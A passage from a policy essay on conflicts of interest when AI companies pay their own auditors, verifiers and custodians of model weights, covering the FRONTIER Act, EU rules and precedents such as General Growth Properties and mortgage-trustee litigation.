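An auditor that charges nothing can still lose access to a company's models. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for an assessment and often get only days. They warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could make them lose access to the next model. In the refusal condition, V would then be the value of that access, which is hard to express in dollars. If a leading developer stopped working with METR, METR's income might hardly change, but it could no longer do much of the work it exists to do.

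AI companies can attach conditions to the access they give evaluators. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, METR (2026) received from OpenAI the final model, a version of it without guardrails, and the unedited record of the model's reasoning. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before it appeared, so the company could block publication of the results.

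The terms were somewhat better for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined a security incident involving OpenAI's agents. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits. OpenAI set the range of dates the investigators could cover, and they worked on its premises for six days over three visits. OpenAI agreed in advance that they could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but it could remove any other non-public information. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI had contained over 100. METR stated at the start of the published report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the text. Such a statement cannot replace the missing material, but readers can learn from it whether the auditor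 thinks something important is missing.

In a footnote, METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. The investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. The footnote is direct evidence that an unpaid auditor can feel pressure, though not that the pressure changed a finding. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice, once to answer their questions and once to supply records they had found missing. A company trying to hide the facts would have been unlikely to do this.

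### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Payment can also come with a confidentiality requirement. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, published FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics for AI. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed original, unpublished problems, and the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch AI added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

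Until then, the public did not know that OpenAI had paid for the test on which it was reporting a record score. In January 2025 a contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians had not known either. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on them, but only verbally.

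Epoch AI then published more of the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was keeping back for independent tests.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of OpenAI's o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. This result does not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the December score came from a different version of the model, probably with more computing time, and from an earlier set of problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated or that Epoch AI altered a result to please it. But a contract had kept the payment hidden from readers judging the score and from mathematicians deciding whether to contribute.

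An AI company could put the same kind of clause in a contract with an auditor or custodian. The 50 reserved solutions were a stronger safeguard than OpenAI's verbal promise because Epoch AI controlled them. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $70,000 for FrontierMath from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in March 2025.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

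Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires the developers it covers to have outside audits from 2028. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but the law bars financial interests between them and fees that depend on the findings.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has similar rules. It would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks, the published documents that explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the results. The developer would have to provide the records, staff and systems that the auditor reasonably needs, but it could require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and could restrict note-taking. The lead auditor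 would sign the report, which would have to disclose any conflicts of interest among the staff involved.

The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough and whether the developer had followed its own rules.

| | Compliance auditor | Licensed IVO |
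|---|---|---|
| Developers that must hire one | Over $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI spending, over three years | Over $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending, over three years |
| What it checks | Whether the developer followed its safety framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
| Government licence | Not required | Required |
| Frequency of reports | Every year | At least every six months |
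| First to receive the report | The developer | The government and the developer at the same time |
| Lawsuits after a catastrophe | Ordinary law applies | Immune, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury |

A developer can read a compliance auditor's report and redact parts of it before the public sees it, but it could not read or redact an IVO's report before officials had read it. The IVO would have to describe any limits on its access, and send a further report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A developer that denied an IVO access could be fined up to $1m a day.

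The bill lists many grounds on which the government must revoke an IVO's licence, including a misleading plan, methods that have become obsolete, and a change that compromises the IVO's independence from the AI industry. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

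The bill does much less to limit the four powers that create the issuer-pays conflict. The developer could choose any licensed IVO, negotiate the fee, decline to renew the contract and dismiss the IVO. The sections on auditors and IVOs contain no term limit, mandatory rotation or protection from dismissal. They explicitly ban fees tied to results for compliance auditors but not for IVOs. However, the department would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs within 180 days and could include such a ban.

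Suppose a developer receives a harsh report in June and hires a different IVO before the next report is due in December. Officials would still have the June report and might well ask about the change, but the bill would not require the developer to explain it. The bill also has no equivalent of the departing auditor's letter that American companies must publish.

As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed that the bill had gone to two House committees on 23 July and made no further progress. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic AI risks, and Illinois's SB 315 is one of the laws it targets.

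### Connecticut and the European Union

Connecticut has adopted a voluntary version of the IVO model. A law enacted in spring 2026 creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs (Weil 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). Certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it from liability. A California bill, SB 813, would have gone further by shielding certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed.

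If any certificate blocks a lawsuit, a developer has a strong incentive to seek the one that is easiest to get. A certificate from a lenient verifier is worth less if a judge can still examine how careful the verifier was.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also relies on evaluators chosen by the developer. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must arrange independent outside evaluations of their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception may be necessary because the field is so small, but the developer conducts the search and has some room to conclude that nobody qualified is available. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

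The EU has stricter rules for auditors of social media and search companies. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The company chooses the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor cannot sell the company other services related to the audit in the year before or the year after it, and cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. If the auditor finds problems, the company has one month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not.

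The FRONTIER Act has neither the ten-year limit nor the ban on other services, though regulations could add them for IVOs. The European limit has had no direct effect yet, because the first audits covered 2023 and 2024 and no auditor will have to leave before about 2033. Until then, a platform can keep or replace its auditor as it likes, much as companies could in the first two terms of Italy's old nine-year system.

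### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that IVOs chosen by developers would repeat the failure of the rating agencies. An IVO would depend on its clients for repeat business, and developers could shop around for the most lenient one. Competition, which supporters expect to improve verification, would then reward leniency. Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the organisation judging the risk would lose money if it was wrong.

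Supporters of IVOs reply that rating agencies did not face the same kind of public control. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, which Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman published before Weil's article, describes a system in which the government decides which outcomes it wants and verifiers compete to show that their methods can deliver them. The government can withdraw a verifier's licence if its plan proves misleading, its independence is compromised or its methods become obsolete. Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea of "regulatory markets" behind this system. Freedman runs Fathom, which turned a related proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation. Ball compares the arrangement to the supervision of banks.

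The two sides are describing different competitions. An IVO would first compete for a licence from the government and then for business from developers. Unless courts, insurers or customers valued extra strictness, a licensed IVO that was stricter than the government required could only lose business, so competition would push every IVO towards the lowest standard the government would tolerate. The dispute is about how high that standard would be and how well the government could enforce it.

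Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1bn in damage. Honest experts could differ widely on that judgment, and Skreta and Veldkamp's work on ratings suggests that developers would then gain a lot by shopping for a favorable IVO.

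Weil also doubts that the government could enforce the standard. The usual argument for private verifiers is that officials understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it. But officials would need much the same expertise to notice when a verifier had become too lenient, and if they had it, they would need private verifiers less.

This objection is strong but not decisive, because checking some of an IVO's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it. The bill would let officials order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, and consult expert panels on whether to revoke its licence. A second IVO could repeat the first one's work, so the government wouldn't have to do the testing. The second IVO's findings would be more convincing if officials chose it, since the developer might otherwise hire another lenient firm.

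Judging IVOs by outcomes is harder, since catastrophes are rare. If a lenient IVO's clients together had a 2% chance of causing one each year, the IVO would still have a 90% chance of a clean record after five years. Less serious incidents would give officials more evidence. The bill would require developers to report thefts of model weights and losses of control within 72 hours, and a pattern of these incidents among one IVO's clients could justify an inspection.

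Both sides also cite older private regulators. Hadfield and Freedman cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the SEC. The comparison supports their case for public supervision but is weak evidence about competition between verifiers. Most stockbrokers must belong to FINRA and cannot leave for a more lenient rival, whereas an AI developer could change its IVO.

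Supporters also often mention Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark certifies the safety of billions of products. Manufacturers pay for its tests, which looks like issuer-pays. Weil replies that Underwriters Laboratories earned its reputation while working for fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned down. He thinks manufacturers' payments do little harm now because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want honest tests. An AI system used in a cyberattack could hurt people who never bought it, so its customers would have less reason to insist on a strict verifier.

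### Licences, clients and immunity from lawsuits

The refusal condition gives a rough idea of how well the threat of losing a licence would work. Suppose four IVOs share eight developers equally, so each IVO has two clients. Each client is worth $10.1m to its IVO, as in the custodian example, and an honest but unwelcome report carries a 60% chance of losing the client. That report costs the IVO about $6m on average. Losing its licence would cost it both clients, worth about $20m, so the threat is enough only if a lenient report carries at least a 30% chance of revocation.

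The chance would have to be 60% with eight IVOs and one client each, but only 15% with two IVOs and four clients each. More competition weakens the threat because each licence is worth less. IVOs may also lose clients more easily. But if there were only two IVOs, the government could hardly revoke one's licence without leaving half the developers unverified. The rating agencies used this kind of power against the SEC in 2010.

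Lawsuits could fill part of the gap. If a lenient report has a 10% chance of discovery, the IVO must stand to lose about $60m to be deterred. Losing its licence would cost it $20m, so damages or fines would have to supply the other $40m. The bill sets fines for developers in its section on verification but none for IVOs, and it removes most of the damages.

The immunity covers losses from catastrophic risks, so an IVO could still face an ordinary claim over a smaller accident. After a catastrophe, victims could sue an IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. Businesses that lost money could not sue. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, and the definition requires an intentional act for a wrongful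 purpose. An IVO that became lenient through the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues describe would therefore be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe.

There are good reasons to limit liability. One catastrophe could cost far more than any verifier owns, and few organisations might take the work without protection. Fear of lawsuits can also lead to bad judgments, as it seems to have done at rating agencies after the Dodd-Frank Act. Immunity makes little difference to the calculation for a small non-profit with $5m in assets, but it matters much more for an IVO owned by a large accounting or security firm, which could pay the missing $40m.

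The immunity weakens supporters' case for IVOs, because it leaves losing the licence as almost the only penalty. Brundage and colleagues recommend a narrower protection for auditors who follow established best practices, designed to avoid a gap in liability. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO needs only to have held a licence at the time of the assessment to be protected, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct.

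### Safeguards proposed for AI auditors

Dean Ball, Gabriel Weil and Bri Treece of Fathom are all among the people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, though the paper says that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. It calls for auditors to be free from commercial influence, and argues that banning fees tied to results is not enough because an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on favourable findings. Brundage and colleagues propose several further safeguards:

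- Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the audit should disclose any they own.
- An auditing firm should not depend on one client for a large part of its revenue, and should keep its audits separate from consulting.
- People who move between an auditor and an AI company, in either direction, should have to wait before working on an audit that involves their former employer.
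- Contracts should follow standard terms, so that a company cannot shop for an auditor willing to accept less access or a narrower scope.
- An independent body, similar to the PCAOB, should inspect auditors' work and be able to revoke their credentials.

Some of these safeguards would be hard to apply in such a small field. There may be too few frontier developers for a specialist auditor to keep each one below 10% or 15% of its fees, the usual limits in other industries. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit might be necessary, or that auditors could also work for other kinds of company. Many of the best-qualified people have recently worked for AI companies and still own shares they cannot easily sell. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees advise on specific technical questions as subcontractors, but not lead an audit.

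The paper also defines four levels of assurance, with stricter requirements at higher levels. At the first, an auditor spends a few weeks testing a system and mostly trusts what the company says about it. At the second, the auditor spends months gathering its own evidence, and must have a wider range of clients and disclose its terms. At the third, several auditors have continuous access to almost everything the company does, and someone other than the company must pay them. The fourth is meant to detect deliberate deception by a company with large resources, and would probably need government involvement.

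Brundage and colleagues consider only the first two levels practical currently. They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1m or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the third and fourth. The largest developers could afford the higher levels. A developer that barely qualified for an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have spent an average of $3.3bn a year on AI, so even a $5m audit would add only about 0.15% to that spending.

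Funding audits from another source is harder to arrange. The paper mentions insurers, government-run funds and industry levies as possible payers but does not recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work. It calls for progress towards such arrangements by the end of 2026, before auditing grows much larger. Illinois has since passed a law requiring developers to pay for their audits, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same for compliance audits nationwide.

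## Whether a custodian paid by the company can refuse its leadership

Any of the five custodians can refuse the chief executive's request for an unrestricted copy of the model by not using a key share. Making the refusal last is much harder because she controls their contracts. How quickly she can replace a custodian may matter more than the income she can take away.

### From the request to the refusal

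Suppose that, under the agreement, her request lapses after ten days unless three custodians have approved it. She says the company will lose a large deal without the copy, and she asks the custodians to keep the matter confidential. They have no access to the company's internal information, so they cannot check her reason. They can ask the directors whether the board has approved the request, but only if they already have the directors' contact details and her request for secrecy does not bind them.

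By Monday evening two custodians have approved because they believe the board would obviously agree. The other three refuse, and she needs only one of them to approve.

On Tuesday the company's chief lawyer writes to the three, arguing that a resolution the board passed last year counts as written approval because it allowed the chief executive to take all necessary steps to win new business. The argument is weak but not absurd. A custodian without its own lawyer has only the company's interpretation to rely on, and one that hires a lawyer may wait several days for advice that the point is arguable.

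A custody agreement needs to name someone outside the company, such as an arbitrator, to settle disputes about its meaning, and to bar custodians from using their key shares until that person decides. Otherwise each custodian must either trust the company's lawyer or accuse the company of breaking its own rules.

If the three custodians still refuse, the leadership has several options. The times in the table assume an ordinary commercial contract.

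| The leadership's next step | When it takes effect | What it can do to the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade a custodian | The same day | Turn a refusal into an approval |
| Withhold fees | The next payment date | Nothing directly, but the custodian loses income |
| Sue | Days for an emergency order, months or years for a full case | Open it if a court orders the custodian to approve |
| Decline to renew | The end of the term | Free a seat for somebody else |
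| Dismiss and replace | As soon as the contract allows | Give a new custodian the same request |

The chief executive could start persuading the three at once by calling them separately and telling each one that the others are changing their minds. This works less well if the agreement lets them talk to one another.

Withholding fees is slower, because a company that paid the yearly retainer in January and makes its request in March has nothing to withhold for ten months. A lawsuit would probably fail if the agreement clearly required the refusal, but the custodian would still have to pay to defend itself. If the company claimed that the delay lost it $50m, a custodian that earns $1.5m a year from the contract might give way rather than pay lawyers for two years.

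### Dismissal compared with lost fees

Suppose the company has prepaid the three custodians who refused but can dismiss them at any time. The chief executive dismisses them on Wednesday, appoints three friends on Thursday and has new key shares issued to the friends on Friday. If each friend is 90% likely to approve, like the pliable custodians in the earlier example, the chance that at least one supplies the missing approval is 99.9%.

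In another case, the company can withhold the three custodians' fees but cannot remove them while the request is open. If each has a 20% chance of giving way under pressure, and they decide independently, the chance that she gets her third approval is 48.8%. That is still far too high, so fees matter too. But prepaying the fees achieved nothing in the first case, because she could ignore the custodians even though they could afford to refuse.

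The comparison depends on how fast the company's leader can replace the custodian. If the contract requires 30 days' notice of dismissal, her request will lapse long before a successor can approve it. She could resubmit it the next month, but a real commercial deadline might have passed by then, and the directors would have had time to hear about the dispute. A stronger rule would bar a successor, for several months, from deciding any request that its predecessor had refused, or any similar request.

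### General Growth Properties

In 2009 the American company General Growth Properties replaced paid outsiders whose consent it needed, and a court allowed it. The company owned or managed more than 200 shopping centres and borrowed against many of them separately, usually through a subsidiary that owned a single property. Lenders wanted each subsidiary to stay out of bankruptcy even if the rest of the group got into trouble, because bankruptcy can stop a lender from seizing the property.

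Some of General Growth's subsidiaries had to have two independent managers and could not file for bankruptcy unless both consented in writing. The National Law Review explains that lenders commonly require such a veto, and that companies supply professional independent directors for a fee. General Growth got its independent managers from one such supplier, Corporation Service Company. At least two of them served on the boards of more than 150 subsidiaries.

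When credit markets froze in 2008, General Growth could not refinance its debts. On 16 April 2009 it put 360 of its companies into bankruptcy, and 28 more followed six days later. In a letter dated 16 April, it told Corporation Service Company that it had dismissed the managers, effective 4 March. A list attached to the letter named 159 subsidiaries. The managers learned of their dismissal only after their successors had voted for bankruptcy.

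Several lenders asked the bankruptcy court to throw out some of the cases, partly because of these firings. Gropper (2009), in *In re General Growth Properties, Inc*, refused, although he called the firings "admittedly surreptitious". The subsidiaries' governing documents did not prohibit them, the fired managers accepted that the company had followed the rules, and their replacements met the definition of an independent manager.

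Gropper's other reason was that the managers had to consider the interests of the subsidiaries' shareholders. An officer of one lender had testified that, from the lender's point of view, an independent manager was "meant to prevent a bankruptcy filing". The operating agreements required the managers to consider only the interests of the subsidiary and its creditors, as far as the law permitted. But the agreements also gave them duties like those of directors under Delaware law, who must serve the shareholders of a solvent company. The subsidiaries were solvent, and General Growth owned them directly or indirectly. Gropper concluded that lenders were mistaken if they thought a manager could sit on a board solely to vote against bankruptcy.

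The group's president, Thomas Nolan, testified that it wanted managers with restructuring experience and enough time for the work, and that it had kept the change quiet to avoid publicity. His explanation was plausible, since the original managers do not appear to have known much about property. An AI company could give an equally respectable reason for replacing a custodian, such as a lack of technical knowledge.

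None of the dismissed managers had refused anything. They kept their seats on some of the group's other boards, where they voted for bankruptcy, so they might well have consented on the boards they were removed from too. But General Growth could choose who held the veto, so it did not have to risk a refusal.

### What the lenders changed

The lenders who settled with General Growth negotiated new terms, which the law firm Kaye Scholer described in *General Growth Properties Project-Level Lenders Fare Well in GGP Bankruptcy Plan* (2009). The plan covered 92 properties and about $9.7bn of debt. Each settling subsidiary would have two independent directors, and the lender would receive at least 15 business days' notice before the company replaced either one. Under such a rule, lenders would have learned of the March replacements about two months before the bankruptcies.

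The lender also gained the right to approve each new director, but under the plan, approval was automatic if the director came from a corporate services provider. General Growth could therefore still replace one paid professional with another. An AI company would have similar freedom if its agreement let it choose any replacement from an approved list of custodians, because its leadership could pick the most compliant one.

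Another proposed term, still under discussion in December 2009, would require directors, as far as the law allowed, to consider the lender's interests and ignore the parent company's when deciding on bankruptcy. The lender could enforce this duty even though it was not a party to the subsidiary's operating agreement.

The parent company would also become liable for a subsidiary's whole loan if the subsidiary chose to file for bankruptcy again. This would penalise the people most likely to want the veto removed, instead of relying on a paid director to resist them. A custody agreement could similarly require the company to pay a large sum to an outside body if the company replaced a custodian during a dispute.

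Kaye Scholer warned against simply copying these terms into other deals, because courts might not enforce terms that no court had approved beforehand. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Integration and Securitization*, the immediate lesson most commentators drew from the case was the familiar one that "bankruptcy-remote is not bankruptcy proof".

One sample clause published by Law Insider, a database of contract terms, bars changes to the rules on independent managers without the consent of every manager, including the independent ones. That would stop a chief executive from rewriting the rules before dismissing anyone. Under another sample clause from the database, an independent director's removal takes effect only when a successor has accepted the post. This does not slow down a company that has a successor waiting, and it prevents an empty seat, which for a custodian of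 model weights is usually safer than a hurried appointment.

### Mortgage trustees who did not act

The trustees of mortgage securities kept their positions, but investors accused them of failing to use their powers. A trustee holds the mortgages for the investors. The bank that assembled the security usually picked the trustee, often another large bank that could expect more such work. The companies that sold the mortgages had made promises about their quality and had to repair, replace or buy back any that fell short. After 2008, investors argued that trustees had known about huge numbers of defective mortgages and had not made the sellers take them back.

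In *BlackRock Core Bond Portfolio v. U.S. Bank National Association*, several dozen funds sued U.S. Bank over 27 trusts that had lost $2bn. They alleged that a conflict of interest had kept the bank from enforcing the funds' rights. Forrest (2016) let parts of the breach-of-contract claim continue but rejected the claim that the bank had been disloyal, because the losses came from alleged breaches of duties already in the contract.

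The contracts also gave trustees a reason not to look for problems. Under one of them, U.S. Bank could assume that no default had occurred unless a responsible officer actually knew of one or received written notice of it. A custodian with a similar clause could assume that the board had approved a request unless someone told it otherwise in writing.

In a larger case, the funds said that Wells Fargo had ignored the defects "to protect its own business interest" and that the trusts had lost $18.8bn by about 2010, according to Courthouse News' *Funds Blame Wells Fargo for Bad-Loan Losses*. Wells Fargo said the claims had no merit. In 2017 a federal judge dismissed the claim that the bank had breached its fiduciary duty but allowed others to proceed, including one that it had failed to avoid conflicts of interest. This history comes from the investors' law firm, Bernstein Litowitz Berger &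 Grossmann, in *BlackRock Core Bond Portfolio, et al. v. Wells Fargo Bank, National Association*.

Wells Fargo agreed in 2018 to pay $43m to settle claims over 271 trusts, or about $159,000 per trust. National Mortgage Professional's *Wells Fargo and BlackRock Settle RMBS Trustee Litigation* reports that the bank did not admit wrongdoing and maintained that it had done what the contracts required. The payment was about 0.2% of the losses the funds had described. Most of those losses came from borrowers who could not pay, so the comparison does not measure the harm a more active trustee would have prevented. But a custodian that expected a penalty of this size, about a decade after a wrongful approval, would have little reason to fear it.

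BNY Mellon won a similar case outright. After a three-week trial in Ohio in 2017, the judge held that the investors had not proved that the bank's conduct caused their losses, according to Orrick.

New York's highest court settled part of the argument in *IKB International, S.A. v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* Garcia (2023) called a trustee's role before a default "essentially ministerial", meaning that the trustee mostly carries out set tasks. In the wider litigation, the contracts for 61 of 86 trusts required the trustee, or somebody acting for it, to make sellers buy back defective mortgages. The other 25 did not name anyone to do this, and the court held that their trustees had a right to enforce the buybacks but no duty to do so. It also dismissed the remaining non-contract claims because they duplicated the contract claims.

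A custodian that only has the right to refuse could approve an improper request without breaking its contract. The agreement therefore has to state when the custodian must refuse.

These cases do not show that trustees stayed passive to please the banks that chose them. The trustees' contracts often gave them few duties, and many required a certain share of investors to request action first. Passivity is also less harmful in custody, because a passive custodian leaves the weights locked. A custodian that has come to approve requests routinely is a greater danger.

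### The narrow duties of escrow agents

Escrow agents hold money, documents or software for two parties and release them once the parties have met agreed conditions. They usually protect themselves with narrow contracts, under which the agent performs only the listed duties, may rely on any document that looks genuine, and does not have to investigate the facts behind it. If the parties disagree, the agent can keep holding the property until they settle the dispute, or hand it to a court and withdraw.

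This caution would partly suit custody, because an agent that waits for a court keeps the weights locked. An escrow agent also has little room for the biased judgment that Moore and colleagues found in auditors. But if the contract let the agent rely on any document that looked genuine, it could accept a forged board resolution, or the company lawyer's generous reading of a real one.

A narrow duty can still work if the test is equally narrow. The custodian could have to confirm each approval directly with at least three directors. It would then need no opinion about the company's strategy, and a letter from the chief executive would not be enough. However, the custodian would have to release a dangerous copy if the board had really approved it. Sparing the custodian from judgment calls makes the agreement rely more on the directors' judgment. Handing the disputed property to a court is also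 risky when the property is a key share, since few courts are equipped to keep one secret. It would be safer for the custodian to keep the share and ask the court for instructions.

### What bad news costs auditors

Auditors provide the best evidence on what it costs to refuse a client, because they sometimes have to publish opinions that their clients dislike. Researchers have generally found that companies change auditors more often after a going-concern warning, which tells investors that the business may not survive another year. Some of these companies fail soon afterwards, so their auditors would have lost part of the fees anyway.

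Healthier clients also retaliate against their auditors. Colorado State University's *Companies that miss earnings expectations are more likely to fire their auditors* (2023) describes research by Eric Lohwasser, which found that companies whose profits fell just short of analysts' forecasts were more likely to dismiss their auditors. A slightly more permissive auditor might have let these companies reach the forecast, and Lohwasser interpreted the dismissals as a penalty for restraining questionable accounting.

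A strict auditor may lose business from companies it has never criticised. *Don't Make Me Look Bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2022) found that audit offices grew more slowly if they issued more adverse opinions on internal controls, which report a serious weakness in a company's safeguards against accounting errors. An earlier version (2019) estimated that each additional adverse opinion led to 2.2% lower growth in clients and 6.1% lower growth in fees over the following year. The calculation excluded clients that left after receiving an adverse opinion, so the figures reflect the choices of all other companies.

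The slower growth lasted two years. Growth slowed more when the criticised company was large or the weakness severe, which suggests that other companies had noticed the opinion. Clients that left the strictest offices tended to move to more lenient ones, and the offices they left ended up with less risky clients, so the companies that most needed a strict auditor were apparently the most likely to avoid one.

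This complicates the argument that other clients keep an outsider honest, because some of those clients' leaders might worry more about a refusal than about a wrongful approval. In the earlier example, refusing cost the custodian an average of about $6m. If refusing also carried a 20% chance of losing a second client of the same value, the cost would rise to about $8m. A refusal would normally stay private, which limits this effect, but a rule that made departing custodians publish their reasons would increase it.

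Auditors still give bad news. Adverse opinions on internal controls fell from 15.88% of the total in the first years of the rule to 4.87% in 2018, perhaps partly because companies had improved their controls. Even so, about one opinion in twenty was still adverse. The offices that issued them mostly grew somewhat more slowly and stayed in business. Reynolds and Francis also found that auditors gave more going-concern warnings to large struggling clients than to small ones.

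Auditors can refuse the clients who pay them, but they have advantages that a custodian may lack. The law requires companies to obtain their opinions, regulators can punish them for false ones, and an audit office usually has enough clients to survive losing one. A custodian with only two or three clients might not recover as easily.

### Conditions for a credible refusal

Nobody has tested a full set of protections for custodians of model weights, but the precedents suggest six conditions under which the three custodians could refuse the company's leadership and expect the model to stay locked.

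The company must not be able to remove a custodian while a request is pending. This protection should continue for several months after a refusal. Otherwise the chief executive could withdraw her request, replace the custodian and ask again. If a custodian has to step aside for an urgent reason, such as the theft of its key share, the seat should stay empty until the dispute is over.

The custodian's fees should already be out of the company's reach, for example in a prepaid trust, but its legal costs also need secure funding. If defending a refusal in court costs $3m, a custodian that makes a profit of $1.5m a year from the contract would lose two years' profit even if it won. The company's promise to reimburse it is not enough, because the company may be the one suing. The mortgage trustees often paid their legal costs from the money they were guarding. According to Frankel's *Pimco Sues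 Wells Fargo, Claims MBS Trustee 'Looted' Trusts*, Pimco, an investor in the Wells Fargo trusts, accused the bank of setting aside about $95m of trust money for its own defence. A New York court dismissed Pimco's suit, and Pimco appealed. Wells Fargo later released $70m of the reserves as part of the settlement. A separate legal fund for custodians would avoid this kind of dispute, provided it did not also cover damages for knowingly approving an improper request.

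A custodian needs to owe a duty to someone besides the company. If the company and the custodian are the only parties to the agreement, they can change it whenever both agree, and the chief executive may have the authority to sign for the company. She could then ask the custodian to waive the requirement for board approval rather than violate it. An outside party, such as a regulator, an insurer or an independent trust, could block this if it had the right to enforce the agreement and any change required its consent. The General Growth lenders sought a similar right after discovering that the managers owed their duties mainly to the parent company.

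Somebody outside the company should also hear about every request when it arrives. If custodians report only their refusals, nobody outside will learn of a request that three of them have wrongly approved. The notice could omit technical secrets, but the company must not be able to block it with a confidentiality clause. It should go out before anyone can use the key shares, because once a copy has been released, the notice would only help to punish people.

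Finally, the leadership must have no other copy of the weights within reach. A refusal achieves nothing if the company keeps a backup or a nearly finished version of the same model outside the custodians' control. The custodians cannot check this from their own offices, so somebody independent has to inspect where the company stores its models, and do so again as it trains new ones.

Meeting some of these conditions can make up for not meeting others. A rich custodian could pay its own lawyers, for instance, and one with many other clients could manage without prepaid fees. But neither could effectively refuse the company's leadership if there were a second copy of what it held, or if a successor could replace it the next day.

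### Custodians who obstruct or fail

One objection to protecting custodians from dismissal is that they may become lazy, unreasonable or unreachable, and the company would still have to pay them. They might refuse proper requests out of excessive caution, or demand favours in return for approval.

The threshold already gives the company some protection against custodians who wrongly refuse requests. Suppose each custodian fails to approve a proper request 5% of the time, through illness, error or stubbornness, and that these failures are independent. With five custodians and a threshold of three, a proper request would fail about 0.1% of the time. That would rise to 1.4% if one custodian always refused, and to 14.3% if two did. The company could therefore wait for one difficult custodian's term to end, but it would need a faster way to remove a second. The failure rates could be higher if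 the custodians all followed the same overcautious legal advice.

The agreement could allow a custodian to be removed for a pattern of failures, such as ignoring three requests in a row or losing a key share. An arbitrator or independent body should decide whether the custodian has failed in this way. A good-faith refusal should not count as a failure, much as the EU protects auditors who disagree with a client. The independent body could also set deadlines for answers and reduce the pay of a custodian that repeatedly missed them, as long as the money did not go back to the company.

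If the custodians refuse a request that the company believes is proper, the company can ask the arbitrator or a court to order them to approve it. This takes longer than dismissing them, and the company could lose a valuable deal because of a mistaken refusal. But the harm from a delay is usually easier to repair than the harm from a wrongful release.

A real emergency is the hardest case because a delay might also cause irreversible harm. The company can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which actions need the custodians. Its staff should be able to shut a model down, cut off a dangerous user or return to an earlier approved version without any outside key share, so that an unreachable custodian cannot delay these safety measures.

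## When the auditor also holds a key

An AI company that wants five custodians may struggle to find five organisations that understand its systems and can keep a secret. Its auditor is an obvious candidate because it already knows the company and has a contract covering confidential material. But an auditor that takes one of the five key shares will later have to check its own work and decisions as a custodian.

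### Self-review and self-interest

Accountants call this a self-review threat. The international ethics board for accountants (IESBA, 2025) defines it as the threat that an accountant "will not appropriately evaluate the results of a previous judgment made" or work done by the accountant or a colleague at the same firm, when the current task relies on those results. A self-interest threat arises when "a financial or other interest" may improperly influence the accountant.

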